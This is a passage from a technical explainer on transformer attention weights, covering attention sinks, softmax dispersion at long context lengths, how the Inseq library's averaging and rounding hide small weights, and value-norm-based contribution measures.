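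For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. It proves that softmax needs sinks for certain tasks, but not that every sink in a real model exists for this reason. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, show that training can concentrate attention even when the task does not require it. In their simplified model, a token with a slightly more useful value vector gets more weight. The extra weight makes its value vector change faster, which increases its advantage, until its weight approaches 1. This may help explain why attention becomes concentrated, but the token that gains the weight in their model supplies the whole output. A typical sink has a short value vector and supplies very little, so something else must keep that vector short.

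In the key-bias account, the sink's key attracts weight from almost any query, and its value adds a small, roughly constant vector at every position. Gu and colleagues' results with an extra key support this account and show that the vector can be exactly zero without increasing the loss. Where the weight goes still matters. In the two layers tested, Oskin found that spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens damaged the model's predictions more than setting the head's entire output to zero.

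Every attention layer averages information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that a sink slows this down by reducing the weight on the other tokens, so that heads add little to each vector. To test the idea, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens' vectors. It spread much more when they removed the start-of-text marker. But the model had learned to rely on the marker, so removing it may have disrupted the heads in other ways too.

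If sinks limit mixing, they should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report both patterns, in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves. But when Gu and colleagues compared five model families using their lower threshold, only Pythia showed clearly more sinks at larger sizes. Their sigmoid models also work without sinks. This is compatible with the idea that too much mixing is harmful, because a sigmoid head can limit mixing by making all its weights small. The evidence best fits a combination of the accounts, in which heads need a way to add very little and a sink provides one under normalised attention. Designers can also build in a way to do this directly, such as a gate that scales down a head's output.

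Some sinks may have another function. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* mentions the view that the model stores information in sinks for later use, and *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that similar-looking sinks can reflect different computations. The first token in a generative model cannot collect information about the text that follows, because it attends only to itself. A later newline could collect information about the text before it, and a sink in a model that attends in both directions could collect it from the whole text.

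### Heads that add almost nothing

If a sink lets a head add almost nothing, a large weight on the first token might seem a good way to find heads that the model does not need for a given text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this and found that it misses most of them. They compared six measures of inactivity:

| Measure | Sign of an inactive head |
|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | High |
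| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Short |
| Average length of all value vectors | Short |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Short |
| Average length of the head's output | Short |

They used each measure both directly and relative to the average for the other heads in the same layer, which gave 12 score functions. For every input, they zeroed the outputs of heads whose scores passed a chosen threshold and measured the change in the model's MMLU accuracy. The 14 models came from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

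Researchers could remove an average of 12.2% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. When they selected heads by average weight on the first token, they could remove only 4.6%. The difference was largest for the OLMo models, where first-token sinks are weak. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, it was 19.5% versus 1.5%. The average length of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best guide to which heads could be removed in 8 of the 14 models, while first-token weight was best in three.

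The 12.2% figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of the other eleven functions for each model, chosen after seeing the results. The selection of heads also changed with every input, and a head that is inactive on one question may be important for another, so the figure does not mean that 12% of a model's heads are useless. MMLU only requires choosing between given answers, so a model might tolerate fewer removals when it has to write a long text.

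Using first-token sinks to detect inactive heads can fail in two ways. A head without a first-token sink may still add almost nothing because it spreads its weight over several tokens with short value vectors. A head that puts 0.7 of its weight on the first token still gives 0.3 to other tokens, which may be enough for an important contribution. The small weights of a head with a sink may therefore produce nearly all of its output.

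### What a small weight means next to a sink

To see how a head divides its attention among the other tokens, one can leave the sinks out and renormalise the remaining weights. If the sinks have a combined mass of m, a token with weight αⱼ has this share of the rest:

αⱼ / (1 − m)

This is the weight softmax would have given the token without the sinks. In an invented example, a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink and divides the remaining 0.2 among 82 content tokens.

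| Token | Attention weight | Share without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.800 | – |
| Content token A | 0.100 | 50% |
| Content token B | 0.020 | 10% |
| Each of 80 other tokens | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| The 80 other tokens together | 0.080 | 40% |

The sink takes 0.8 of the attention, so token B's weight of 0.02 is a tenth of the attention paid to content. The 80 other tokens are each minor, but together they hold 8% of the attention mass, which is 40% of the mass on content. If a method drops them, the tail mass τ is only 0.08. This understates the loss if the sink's value vector is close to zero, because the head has then lost 40% of the weight that carried information.

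The size of the correction varies between layers of the same model. In layer 2 of Mistral-7B, sinks receive 84% of the attention on average, and at that level a weight of 0.002 is 1.25% of the remaining attention. In layer 13, the average is at most 39%, and the same weight is about 0.3% of the remainder. A fixed threshold such as 0.001 therefore removes tokens of very different relative importance in the two layers.

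Rescaled weights can overstate how much of a token's value vector reaches the output. If a sink has a weight of 0.99, a token with a weight of 0.005 has half of the remaining attention, but the head still multiplies its value vector by the original weight of 0.005. Rescaled weights are still useful for comparing content tokens within one head.

The result also depends on which tokens count as sinks. Oskin's broad definition may include some tokens that carry real content. In the example, treating token A as a second sink would raise token B's share from 10% to 20% without changing B's weight or its contribution to the output.

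## What happens to small weights as the context grows?

Softmax weighs each token against all the others, so a token loses weight as the text gets longer even if its own score stays the same. Suppose that one relevant token scores 10 above all the other tokens, which have equal scores. Among n visible tokens, its weight is

α = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

where e¹⁰ is about 22,026.

| Visible tokens | Weight of the relevant token | Weight of each other token | All other tokens together |
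|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.00004 | 0.043 |
| 32,768 | 0.402 | 0.00002 | 0.598 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.000001 | 0.978 |

Each small weight shrinks as the context grows, but their combined share of the attention rises from 4% to 98%. At a million tokens, the head's output is almost entirely an average of irrelevant value vectors.

### Why every weight falls in proportion to 1/n

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this dispersion happens in any softmax head whose scores stay within a fixed range. Let all scores lie between m and M, and call the difference δ = M − m the spread. The numerator of a weight is at most exp(M), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m). Therefore

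αⱼ ≤ exp(M) / (n · exp(m)) = e^δ / n

Swapping m and M gives the lower bound e^(−δ) / n. Since δ does not depend on n, every weight falls in proportion to 1/n. Any fixed set of k tokens receives at most k · e^δ / n of the attention, which approaches zero as the context grows.

Some models divide all scores by a temperature θ before softmax. This replaces δ with δ/θ in the proof, so the result holds for any temperature above zero. At zero, the token with the highest score would get all the weight.

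The scores stay within a fixed range because the vocabulary is finite, so the first layer receives vectors from a finite set. Feed-forward networks are continuous functions, so they map a bounded region to another bounded region. Attention averages value vectors, so its output is never larger in magnitude than the largest of them. The magnitudes of the queries and keys in every layer therefore have an upper limit that does not depend on the context length n, and so do those of their dot products. Rotary position encoding, which most current models use, preserves this limit because it rotates queries and keys without lengthening them. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) proves that attention still dilutes with this encoding. A penalty that kept growing with distance would break the assumption of a fixed range, because it would lower the scores of distant tokens without limit.

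How soon dispersion matters depends on the spread δ. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through Gemma 2B and 7B and found average spreads of 5.7 and 5.8. With a spread of 5.7, no token in a text of that length can have a weight above 0.075. These averages are low compared with the measurements of attention sinks. The spread must be at least 9.7 for one token among 4,000 to get 0.8 of the weight, so most heads in these models cannot have had such a strong sink on this file.

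The widest spreads were much larger, at 14.8 and 32.7. With a spread of 14.8, the upper bound on a weight stays above 1, and so does not limit the weight, until the text exceeds about 2.6 million tokens. With a spread of 32.7, the bound stays above 1 even beyond 100 trillion tokens. The theorem is correct for every such model in the limit, but it does not prevent the sharpest heads from concentrating on one token at the lengths people use today.

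### Sharp heads on longer inputs

To observe dispersion directly, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head. Each input was a set of items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes. The network had to output the class of the item with the highest priority. Trained on sets of 5 to 16 items, it learned to concentrate its attention weight on that item. On larger sets, the weights spread out until they were nearly even.

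| Items | Accuracy with standard softmax | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the network had lost almost all its ability at 16,384 items. One reason is the larger denominator. Another is that the priorities always come from the same range, so the best two items get closer together as the set grows, and the head has to separate closer scores. The average difference between the best two priorities is 1/17 with 16 items and about 1/16,000 with 16,384.

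Adaptive temperature is the researchers' remedy. The program computes the weights once and measures their entropy H. A fitted formula then gives a temperature, and the program computes softmax again with it:

θ ≈ 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴)

At an entropy of 2, the temperature θ is about 0.48, which roughly doubles every difference between scores. The method never raises θ above 1, because that would flatten the weights. It also avoids a temperature of zero, because in large sets the right item does not always have the highest score.

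The gains were statistically significant from 64 items upwards but small, possibly in part because of the formula. Its value exceeds 1 at an entropy of about 6, which is equivalent to even attention over about 400 items. The method therefore makes no correction there, although that is where the head most needs one.

Veličković and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on 30 algorithmic tasks written as text. Using adaptive temperature in both training and testing improved results on nearly all the tasks, though not on some that fill much of the model's context, such as heapsort. They call the method ad hoc and point out that their theorem still applies to it.

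### How fast should scores grow with length?

The example also shows what it would take to stop dispersion. For a token to keep a weight p against n − 1 equal competitors, its score must exceed theirs by

Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a similar result. The gap must grow by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. The relevant token needs a gap of 13.4 instead of 10 to keep 40% of the attention among a million tokens, and a gap of 20 would give it 99.8%.

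Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, proposed multiplying all scores by log n. With natural logarithms, a gap of Δ becomes Δ ln n, and the relevant token's weight becomes

1 / (1 + (n − 1) · n^(−Δ))

If Δ is above 1, this weight approaches 1 as the text grows. The theorem no longer applies because the spread of the scaled scores increases with n. If Δ is below 1, the weight still falls towards zero. In a translation test, scaling helped significantly when the model was trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, but made no significant difference when the training and test lengths matched.

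The right rate of growth depends on how many competitors score close to the top. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, count the tokens N(t) that score within t of the highest one, including that token, and define

Λ = the largest value of ln N(t) / t over all t > 0

They prove that if the scaling factor grows more slowly than Λ, the difference between the two largest weights shrinks to zero, and if it grows faster, one token's weight approaches 1. In the example, all n tokens have scores within 10 of the highest, so Λ is ln n / 10, which is 1.04 at 32,768 tokens and 1.38 at a million. An unscaled head has a factor of 1, just below Λ at 32,768 tokens, and the relevant token gets just under half the attention weight there.

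Λ grows at a different rate when the scores are arranged differently. Gaussian scores, for example, need a factor that grows like √(log n), the rule behind *Scale-invariant Attention*. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) analyses random tokens that fall closer to the query as the text grows, and finds that a head then needs a factor that grows like a power of n to keep concentrating on a few of them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive log n for a simplified model. They find that with too little scaling, all tokens' vectors collapse to a single direction, and with too much, the tokens stop exchanging information.

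Tests on trained models have not produced a single rule either. Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than the 8,192 tokens it was trained on, and it predicted them best when the factor grew like (log n)² or slightly faster. When they trained a 124-million-parameter model with an adjustable factor for every position, the learned factors grew only like (log n)^0.4 to (log n)^0.5. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that one model needed 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 times its usual score scale at two, four and eight times its training length. Scaling by log n would give 1.2 at double the training length only if that length were 32 tokens. Still, a factor that grows with position can work better than a fixed one. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), retrieval of hidden facts from long texts was more reliable with a logarithmic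 factor than with a constant 1.5, and least reliable with no scaling.

### Can a head still tell its tokens apart?

Replacing the exponential in softmax with another function does not by itself prevent dispersion. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) considers any smooth, positive function of the score, divided by its total over all tokens. If the scores stay in a fixed range and the function doesn't depend on the number of tokens, n, every weight is again proportional to 1/n. The proof doesn't cover functions that can reach zero, such as entmax. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), entmax can keep a constant weight on a few high-scoring tokens at any context length.

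Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues also examine how well a head separates the N tokens with the largest weights from the rest. They multiply each token's vector by its weight, add up the selected ones to get a vector s, and total the distances from s to the weighted vectors of the unselected tokens. They conclude that this total must collapse once N grows in proportion to the length of the text. Their bound does not establish this, because it keeps growing with the text when N is always half the tokens. The total does reach zero when every token is selected, but only because no unselected tokens remain.

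Their second measure counts a selected token as distinguishable if its weighted vector is at least as close to s as the nearest unselected one. When GPT-2 processed *War and Peace*, the distinguishable share fell until N was about 16, then levelled off at 70–85%. The researchers describe about 80% as a hard limit, but that number comes from the measurement, while their theorem gives bounds that vary with the weights and distances. The measure is also a poor indicator of lost information. Unselected tokens have tiny weights, so their weighted vectors are close to zero, and a selected token passes if its weighted vector points in roughly the same direction as s. A token that fails may still have changed the output in a way that later layers can use.

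In a third test, they compared the total distance with the value expected for N tokens chosen at random. Once N reached about 6% of the text (roughly 60 of 1,024 tokens), the two no longer differed significantly across GPT-2's 144 heads. This suggests that only a small group stands out by this measure, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that the other weights are interchangeable.

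### How models handle a million tokens

Attention still disperses in models with million-token contexts wherever they use ordinary softmax over the whole text, but designers can limit this. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes two ways to do so: sharpening the scores as the text grows and restricting which tokens can receive weight.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes the first approach. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on texts of 256,000 tokens and advertises a context of 10 million tokens, with temperature scaling applied to attention when the model runs. *Ministral 3* (2026) reaches 256,000 tokens by combining position-based temperature scaling with YaRN, a method for extending context that also rescales scores. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-1M also uses YaRN.

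*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that instead reduce the number of entries competing in the softmax. Some layers compress the stored tokens into fewer entries and apply softmax only to a selected subset. Others compress the tokens much more heavily and attend to all the resulting entries. Local layers, such as those in Gemma 4, limit attention to a fixed window of tokens. None of these reports isolates how much of the model's long-context ability comes from countering dispersion.

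Keeping only selected tokens can greatly change their attention weights. In the opening example, keeping the relevant token and 999 others out of a million removes 98% of the attention mass, and renormalisation raises the relevant token's weight from 0.022 to 0.957. Removing a tail with a large total mass can therefore improve the output.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this at nearly a million tokens in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. It was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents but only 0.2% with 10,000. In layer 19, the small weights on wrong documents together came to dominate the attention output. Their contribution rose from 0.28 to 0.87 of the output's length, while the correct document's fell from 0.91 to 0.01. (The shares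 need not add up to 1, because the vectors point in different directions.)

Dispersion at fixed scores explains only part of this collapse. In the six heads that carried the retrieval signal, the correct document's typical attention mass fell from 0.82 to 0.002, and its odds against all the others fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents accounts for a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of 140 came from the correct document's score falling relative to the others'.

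Scaling scores by log n, with a learned multiplier, raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Keeping only the 256 best-scoring documents from layer 17 onwards raised it to 18.8%. With scaling, the correct document still typically received only 0.02 of the attention in those heads. A small share may therefore sometimes be enough for a correct answer, although the share may have been higher on the questions the model got right.

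Gollapudi and colleagues also gave the test to Gemini-3-flash, a commercial long-context model, without any special training. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, but they did not measure its attention weights. A conventional search model, which compares each document with the question separately, also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%. Much of Gemini's decline may therefore come from having to choose among a larger number of similar documents, which would make the task harder even without dispersion.

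## What does Inseq show about attention weights, and what does it leave out?

Inseq, a free Python library, can extract attention weights from most of the text-generating models in Hugging Face's Transformers library as the models run. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a toolkit for attribution, which means scoring how much each input token influenced each generated token.

A model that classifies a text makes one prediction, so one score per input token is enough. A generative model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, and each prediction has its own set of scores. Inseq computes these scores and shows them as a coloured table, with a row for each token that could have had an influence and a column for each generated token.

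### Twelve methods in three families

The current version is 0.7.1, which piwheels' *inseq* page dates to 6 March 2026. The project's description, Inseq's *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models*, lists twelve attribution methods:

| Family | Methods | Basis of a token's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Saliency, input × gradient, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, integrated gradients and two variants of it | How the output responds to changes in the token's input vector |
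| Internals | Attention | Numbers that the model computes anyway |
| Perturbation | Occlusion, LIME, value zeroing, ReAGent | How the output or the internal vectors change when the method removes or alters something |

*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) presents the newest perturbation methods, value zeroing and ReAGent, with version 0.6.0. Value zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero and checks how much the resulting vectors change, so it measures the token's effect inside the model more directly than an attention weight does.

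Inseq's attention method copies the model's attention weights without testing whether a token with a large weight changed the prediction. Sarti and colleagues warn that researchers still dispute how faithfully any of Inseq's attribution methods describe a model's behaviour, and they advise against using its explanations in high-risk settings.

Inseq gives researchers access to attention weights, but the 2023 paper that introduced it does not measure how those weights are distributed. Both of the paper's case studies use gradient methods. One examines how a Turkish-to-English model translates a gender-neutral pronoun in sentences about 49 occupations, and finds that the model chose "she" only five times. The other looks for the layers of GPT-2 that matter most for recalling facts. Neither study counts small weights or reports how many tokens hold most of the attention mass, so the paper is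 not evidence that attention is sparse or that it is spread out.

### What the attention method returns

In the source code published by Inseq (2021), the method takes the attention weights from the model's forward pass, the calculation that produces a prediction, and rearranges them into an array with separate dimensions for layers and heads. It does not average, filter or round them.

The attention weights Inseq returns depend on the type of model. For a decoder-only model, it returns the self-attention weights over the prompt and the text generated so far. For an encoder-decoder model, such as a translation system, it returns the cross-attention weights as the scores of the source tokens. If the user also asks for scores on the text generated so far, it adds the decoder's self-attention weights. Inseq stores the encoder's self-attention weights, which describe how the source tokens attend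 to one another, in a separate field.

The method's scores also do not depend on which token the model chose. A head computes its weights at a position before the model picks the next token, so they are the same whether the model continues with "cat" or "dog". A gradient method starts from a particular output, by default the probability of the generated token, and can give different scores for the two words. Attention weights therefore cannot explain why a model chose one word over another. The choice affects the weights only at later steps, when the chosen token is part of the input.

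Since version 0.6.0, Inseq's attention method has needed only the last generation step. A decoder's earlier positions cannot see later tokens, so one pass over the finished text gives the weights for every step. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, a copy of the release notes, this made the method faster, but users now need a second run to collect other measurements, such as the probability of each generated token.

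### Extracting the full distribution

The following code translates a sentence into French and extracts the weights before any averaging:

```python
import inseq

model = inseq.load_model("Helsinki-NLP/opus-mt-en-fr", "attention")
out = model.attribute(
    "The museum closes early on Mondays in winter.",
    attribute_target=True,
)

cross = out[0].source_attributions    # cross-attention
own = out[0].target_attributions      # decoder self-attention

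w = cross[:, 2, 3, 4]                 # one head at one step
w = w[~w.isnan()]                     # drop missing values
print(w.sum())                        # about 1
tail_mass = w.sort(descending=True).values[3:].sum()
```

The last line gives the tail mass τ when the three largest weights are kept. For a decoder-only model, the `attribute_target` option has no effect, and all the weights are in `target_attributions`.

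The four dimensions of each array are the attended token, the generated token, the layer and the head. In Inseq's tutorial, a short sentence produces a 12 × 16 × 6 × 8 cross-attention array, for 12 source tokens, 16 generated tokens, 6 layers and 8 heads per layer. Python counts from zero, so layer index 3 and head index 4 select the fifth head of the fourth layer, although the tutorial describes this as the fourth head of the third layer.

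It is worth checking that the weights add up to 1, because Inseq's changelog records a bug, fixed after version 0.6.0, that replaced some zeros in the attention array with NaN, the marker for a missing number. A count of very small weights made with an affected version would have missed the tokens whose weights had rounded to zero.

The method is practical only for fairly short texts, because the array grows with the square of the text's length. For a model with 1,024 heads, such as Mistral-7B, a text of 2,048 tokens gives about 4.3 billion entries, or 8.6 GB at two bytes each. A text of 32,768 tokens would need 2.2 terabytes. About half of the entries are zeros for later tokens that the head cannot use, but they still take up space. For long texts, a program has to compute its statistics layer by layer and discard the weights as it goes.

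### How averaging invents and hides structure

Most users see a table instead of the full array. To make the table, Inseq reduces the layers and heads to a single number per pair of tokens. Sarti and colleagues call this aggregation "a fundamental but often overlooked step". Inseq's source code averages attention over heads and over layers by default, and the `show()` command applies both means unless the user switches aggregation off.

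The default was different in version 0.3.3, from January 2023, which averaged over the heads of the final layer only, according to Ecosyste.ms. Version 0.5.0 moved aggregation to a separate step after extraction. Attention maps of the same sentence made with default settings can therefore differ between versions of Inseq.

Averaging can make sharp attention look divided. Suppose that two heads each put nearly all their weight on one token, but on different tokens:

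| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the average, attention looks split between A and B, although neither head divides its attention between them. Keeping only the largest weight leaves a tail mass of 0.03 in each head, but 0.51 in the average. With hundreds of heads that peak on different tokens, the average can look almost uniform. An averaged map's entropy is never lower than the heads' average entropy, and its *k* largest weights never sum to more than the heads' own *k* largest weights do on average. Averaged maps therefore tend to overstate how many tokens a single head needs.

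Inseq can also take the maximum instead of the mean. In this example, the larger value in each row is 0.97 for both A and B, so the rescaled map is still split evenly between them.

Averaging can also hide a large weight, so a near-zero entry in an averaged map doesn't prove that every head gave the token a near-zero weight. If one of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it almost nothing, the average is about 0.0009, the same as if every head had given it 0.0009. Even an average of 0.0001 could include a head with a weight of about 0.1, since one head's weight can be up to 1,024 times the average. Such heads can be important, as in Gollapudi and colleagues' retrieval model, where six heads carried the signal that identified the right document.

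For translation models, the default adds another distortion. After averaging, Inseq combines the weights on the source and on the translation so far into a single column, then rescales the column to add up to 1. Each set of weights already adds up to 1, so rescaling halves every value. A displayed score of 0.30 on a source word therefore means an average cross-attention weight of 0.60. The source and the translation so far also each receive exactly half of the total at every step, so the table cannot show which of them influenced the next word more.

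Merging tokens can also lose attention mass. Inseq can combine the pieces of a long word, or a whole span of text, into one row. By default, it keeps the score with the largest absolute value in the span instead of adding the scores. If 300 tokens in a span each have a weight of 0.0003, they hold 0.09 of the attention together, but the merged row would show 0.0003. The user has to select the sum to preserve the mass when merging source tokens.

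### Hundreds of zeros that hold a quarter of the mass

Rounding hides small weights even when the table shows a single head. In versions before 0.7.0, Inseq's display code rounds scores to two decimals in a console and three in a notebook. In the console, every score below 0.005 appears as zero.

Suppose a head has 630 visible tokens. It gives 0.15 to each of five tokens and 0.0004 to each of the other 625.

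| Tokens | Weight of each | Shown in the console | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 625 | 0.0004 | 0.0 | 0.25 |

The console shows five nonzero weights and 625 zeros. Together, the weights shown as zero make up a quarter of the attention, more than any one of the five visible tokens receives. The notebook's third decimal makes no difference here, because 0.0004 also rounds to 0.000. If a head attended evenly to 300 tokens, the console would show only zeros.

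A reader can detect the loss by adding up a column, since the visible numbers sum to 0.75 instead of 1. But the reader can't tell from the sum whether the missing 0.25 was spread over all 625 tokens or over a hundred of them.

By default, Inseq's colours make small scores hard to tell apart, because the colour scale extends to the largest score in any of the displayed examples. If an attention sink has a score of 0.8, a token with 0.02 gets a colour only a fortieth of the way up the scale. Users can set a lower maximum to make differences between the smaller scores easier to see.

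Inseq rounds scores only for display, so the stored scores keep their full precision. Users can export them as a table, but the export also averages over layers and heads unless they turn this off. Version 0.7.0 may have changed the display, since its release title is "Interactive Visualizations, New Aggregators and more", according to Gitpedia's *Inseq* page.

### Sinks in translation cross-attention

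Averages are even harder to interpret when nearly every head gives most of its weight to the same token. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (May 2026) reported this pattern in the cross-attention of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They had the 600-million-parameter version, which has 12 decoder layers with 16 heads each, translate 1,000 English sentences into four African languages. They sorted the source tokens into four types and added up the cross-attention weights over all layers, heads and steps.

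| Target language | Content tokens | Structural markers | Punctuation | Language tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Somali | 13.3% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Kikuyu | 9.4% | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Luo | 9.2% | 85.7% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Nearly all the weight on structural markers went to the marker that ends the source sentence. Mutisya and Mugane suggest that the decoder attends to this marker when no content token is relevant, much as generative models attend to their first token. They also argue that the marker's identity matters more than its position, but the marker always comes last, and they did not move it to test this.

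In another test with 200 English sentences, content tokens received 17–20% of the attention in translations into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi. Mutisya and Mugane tested eight target languages, always with English as the source and the same model, and conclude that the effect is universal across the model's 200 languages. It may be weaker in other language pairs or translation systems.

The source sentences averaged only 22.4 tokens, so most of the small weights here result from the sink rather than text length. If about 20 of those tokens are content, each receives an average weight of 0.008 in the Swahili translations and 0.005 in the Luo ones. Including the translation would halve both averages, and Inseq's console would then round them to zero.

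To show how the sink distorts corpus averages, Mutisya and Mugane use a measure they call similarity. It is the cosine between a sentence's average attention weights, a₁ to aₙ, and perfectly even weights. Because the weights add up to 1, the cosine simplifies to

similarity = 1 / √(n · (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²))

The similarity is 1 for even attention and falls as attention becomes more concentrated. It does not measure how well attention matches a correct alignment of words. Suppose a sentence has 22 tokens, the end marker gets 0.83 of the attention, and the other 21 tokens share the rest equally. The similarity is then 0.26. Removing the marker raises it to 1, although the relative weights of the other tokens have not changed.

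The measured change was smaller but still large. The researchers calculated the similarity both with teacher forcing, where the decoder is fed a reference translation, and with the decoder continuing from its own output.

| Text given to the decoder | All source tokens | Content tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Reference translation | 36.7% | 70.7% |
| The model's own output | 28.7% | 53.8% |

Removing the sinks nearly doubled both values and widened the gap between them from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points. Mutisya and Mugane interpret the gap to mean that attention is more diffuse when the model works from its own output. But by their own definition, the lower similarity means that attention is more concentrated.

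Some of their other results are doubtful too. They report entropies of 6.5 to 6.9 bits for attention over content tokens, but attention over 22.4 tokens can have an entropy of at most about 4.5 bits, which it reaches when it is uniform. Higher values would be possible if the calculation covered the whole matrix of source and translated tokens, but then longer translations would also raise them. Their description of attention in Somali as both unusually spread out and sharply peaked depends on these entropies. The text also puts the language tag's share at 40–45% at one point, while the table has 1.7% for Somali and at most 2.0% for any of the four languages. The shares by token type are more reliable, because they are simple sums and add up to 100% for each language.

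### Removing sinks before or after averaging

Mutisya and Mugane make this correction by setting the weights of markers, language tags and punctuation to zero and renormalising the rest. They do this separately for every step, layer and head before averaging. Inseq users can apply the same correction to the full array, but not to the default table, where the heads are already mixed.

The order of the two steps matters. For example, one head might give 0.99 to the end marker and 0.01 to token A, while another gives 0.10 to the marker and 0.90 to token B.

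| Procedure | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the marker in each head, then average | 50% | 50% |
| Average the heads, then remove the marker | 1% | 99% |

Removing the marker first counts both heads equally, even if one has almost no attention left for content. This is useful for studying how each head divides its attention among the content tokens. Averaging first preserves the difference in how much weight the two heads gave to content, so it is better for estimating how much attention each token received overall. Mutisya and Mugane recommend reporting raw and filtered figures side by side. A study that reports filtered averages also needs to state the order of the two steps, because the same weights can make token A look as important as token B or almost irrelevant, depending on that order.

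## Does a token with a small weight have a small influence?

How much a token adds to a head's output depends on its attention weight and on the length and direction of its value vector. A token can also have an indirect influence. If earlier layers have copied its content into other positions, a later head can get that content from those positions while giving the token itself a weight near zero.

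### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector that a head adds up. If ṽⱼ is token j's value vector after the layer's last matrix has transformed it, and ‖ ‖ stands for length, their measure is

αⱼ‖ṽⱼ‖

This is exactly how far the head's output would move if token j's vector were removed from the sum and the other weights stayed the same.

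Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. On average, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths within a head was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The separator token, one of BERT's sinks, tended to have shorter vectors where it had larger weights (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06, so long vectors did not usually make up for small weights.

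Rarer words in BERT tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). Common words therefore contribute less because their vectors are shorter, not because their weights are smaller. If "the" and an unusual name both have a weight of 0.001, the name probably adds more to the output.

Translation can be used to check the measure, because reference alignments show which source word corresponds to each translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English model five times and, for each translated word, picked the source word with the largest attention weight or the largest weight times length. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with weight times length. Averaged over all layers, both did badly, with error rates of 68.5% and 60.4%.

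### The contribution weight

Weight times length ignores direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore measure how far each weighted vector extends in the direction of the output o. They call the result the contribution weight:

cⱼ = (o · αⱼṽⱼ) / ‖o‖²

The contribution weights add up to 1, because the weighted vectors add up to o. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative. Writing the dot product as two lengths times a cosine splits the contribution weight into three factors:

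cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, ṽⱼ)

These are the attention weight, the relative norm (the length of the value vector compared with that of the output) and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The following invented example has three tokens and vectors with two entries.

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
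| A | 0.60 | (−0.1, 0.5) | (−0.06, 0.30) | 0.31 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.30 | (0.2, −1.0) | (0.06, −0.30) | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.10 | (3.0, 0.0) | (0.30, 0.00) | 0.30 | 1.0 |

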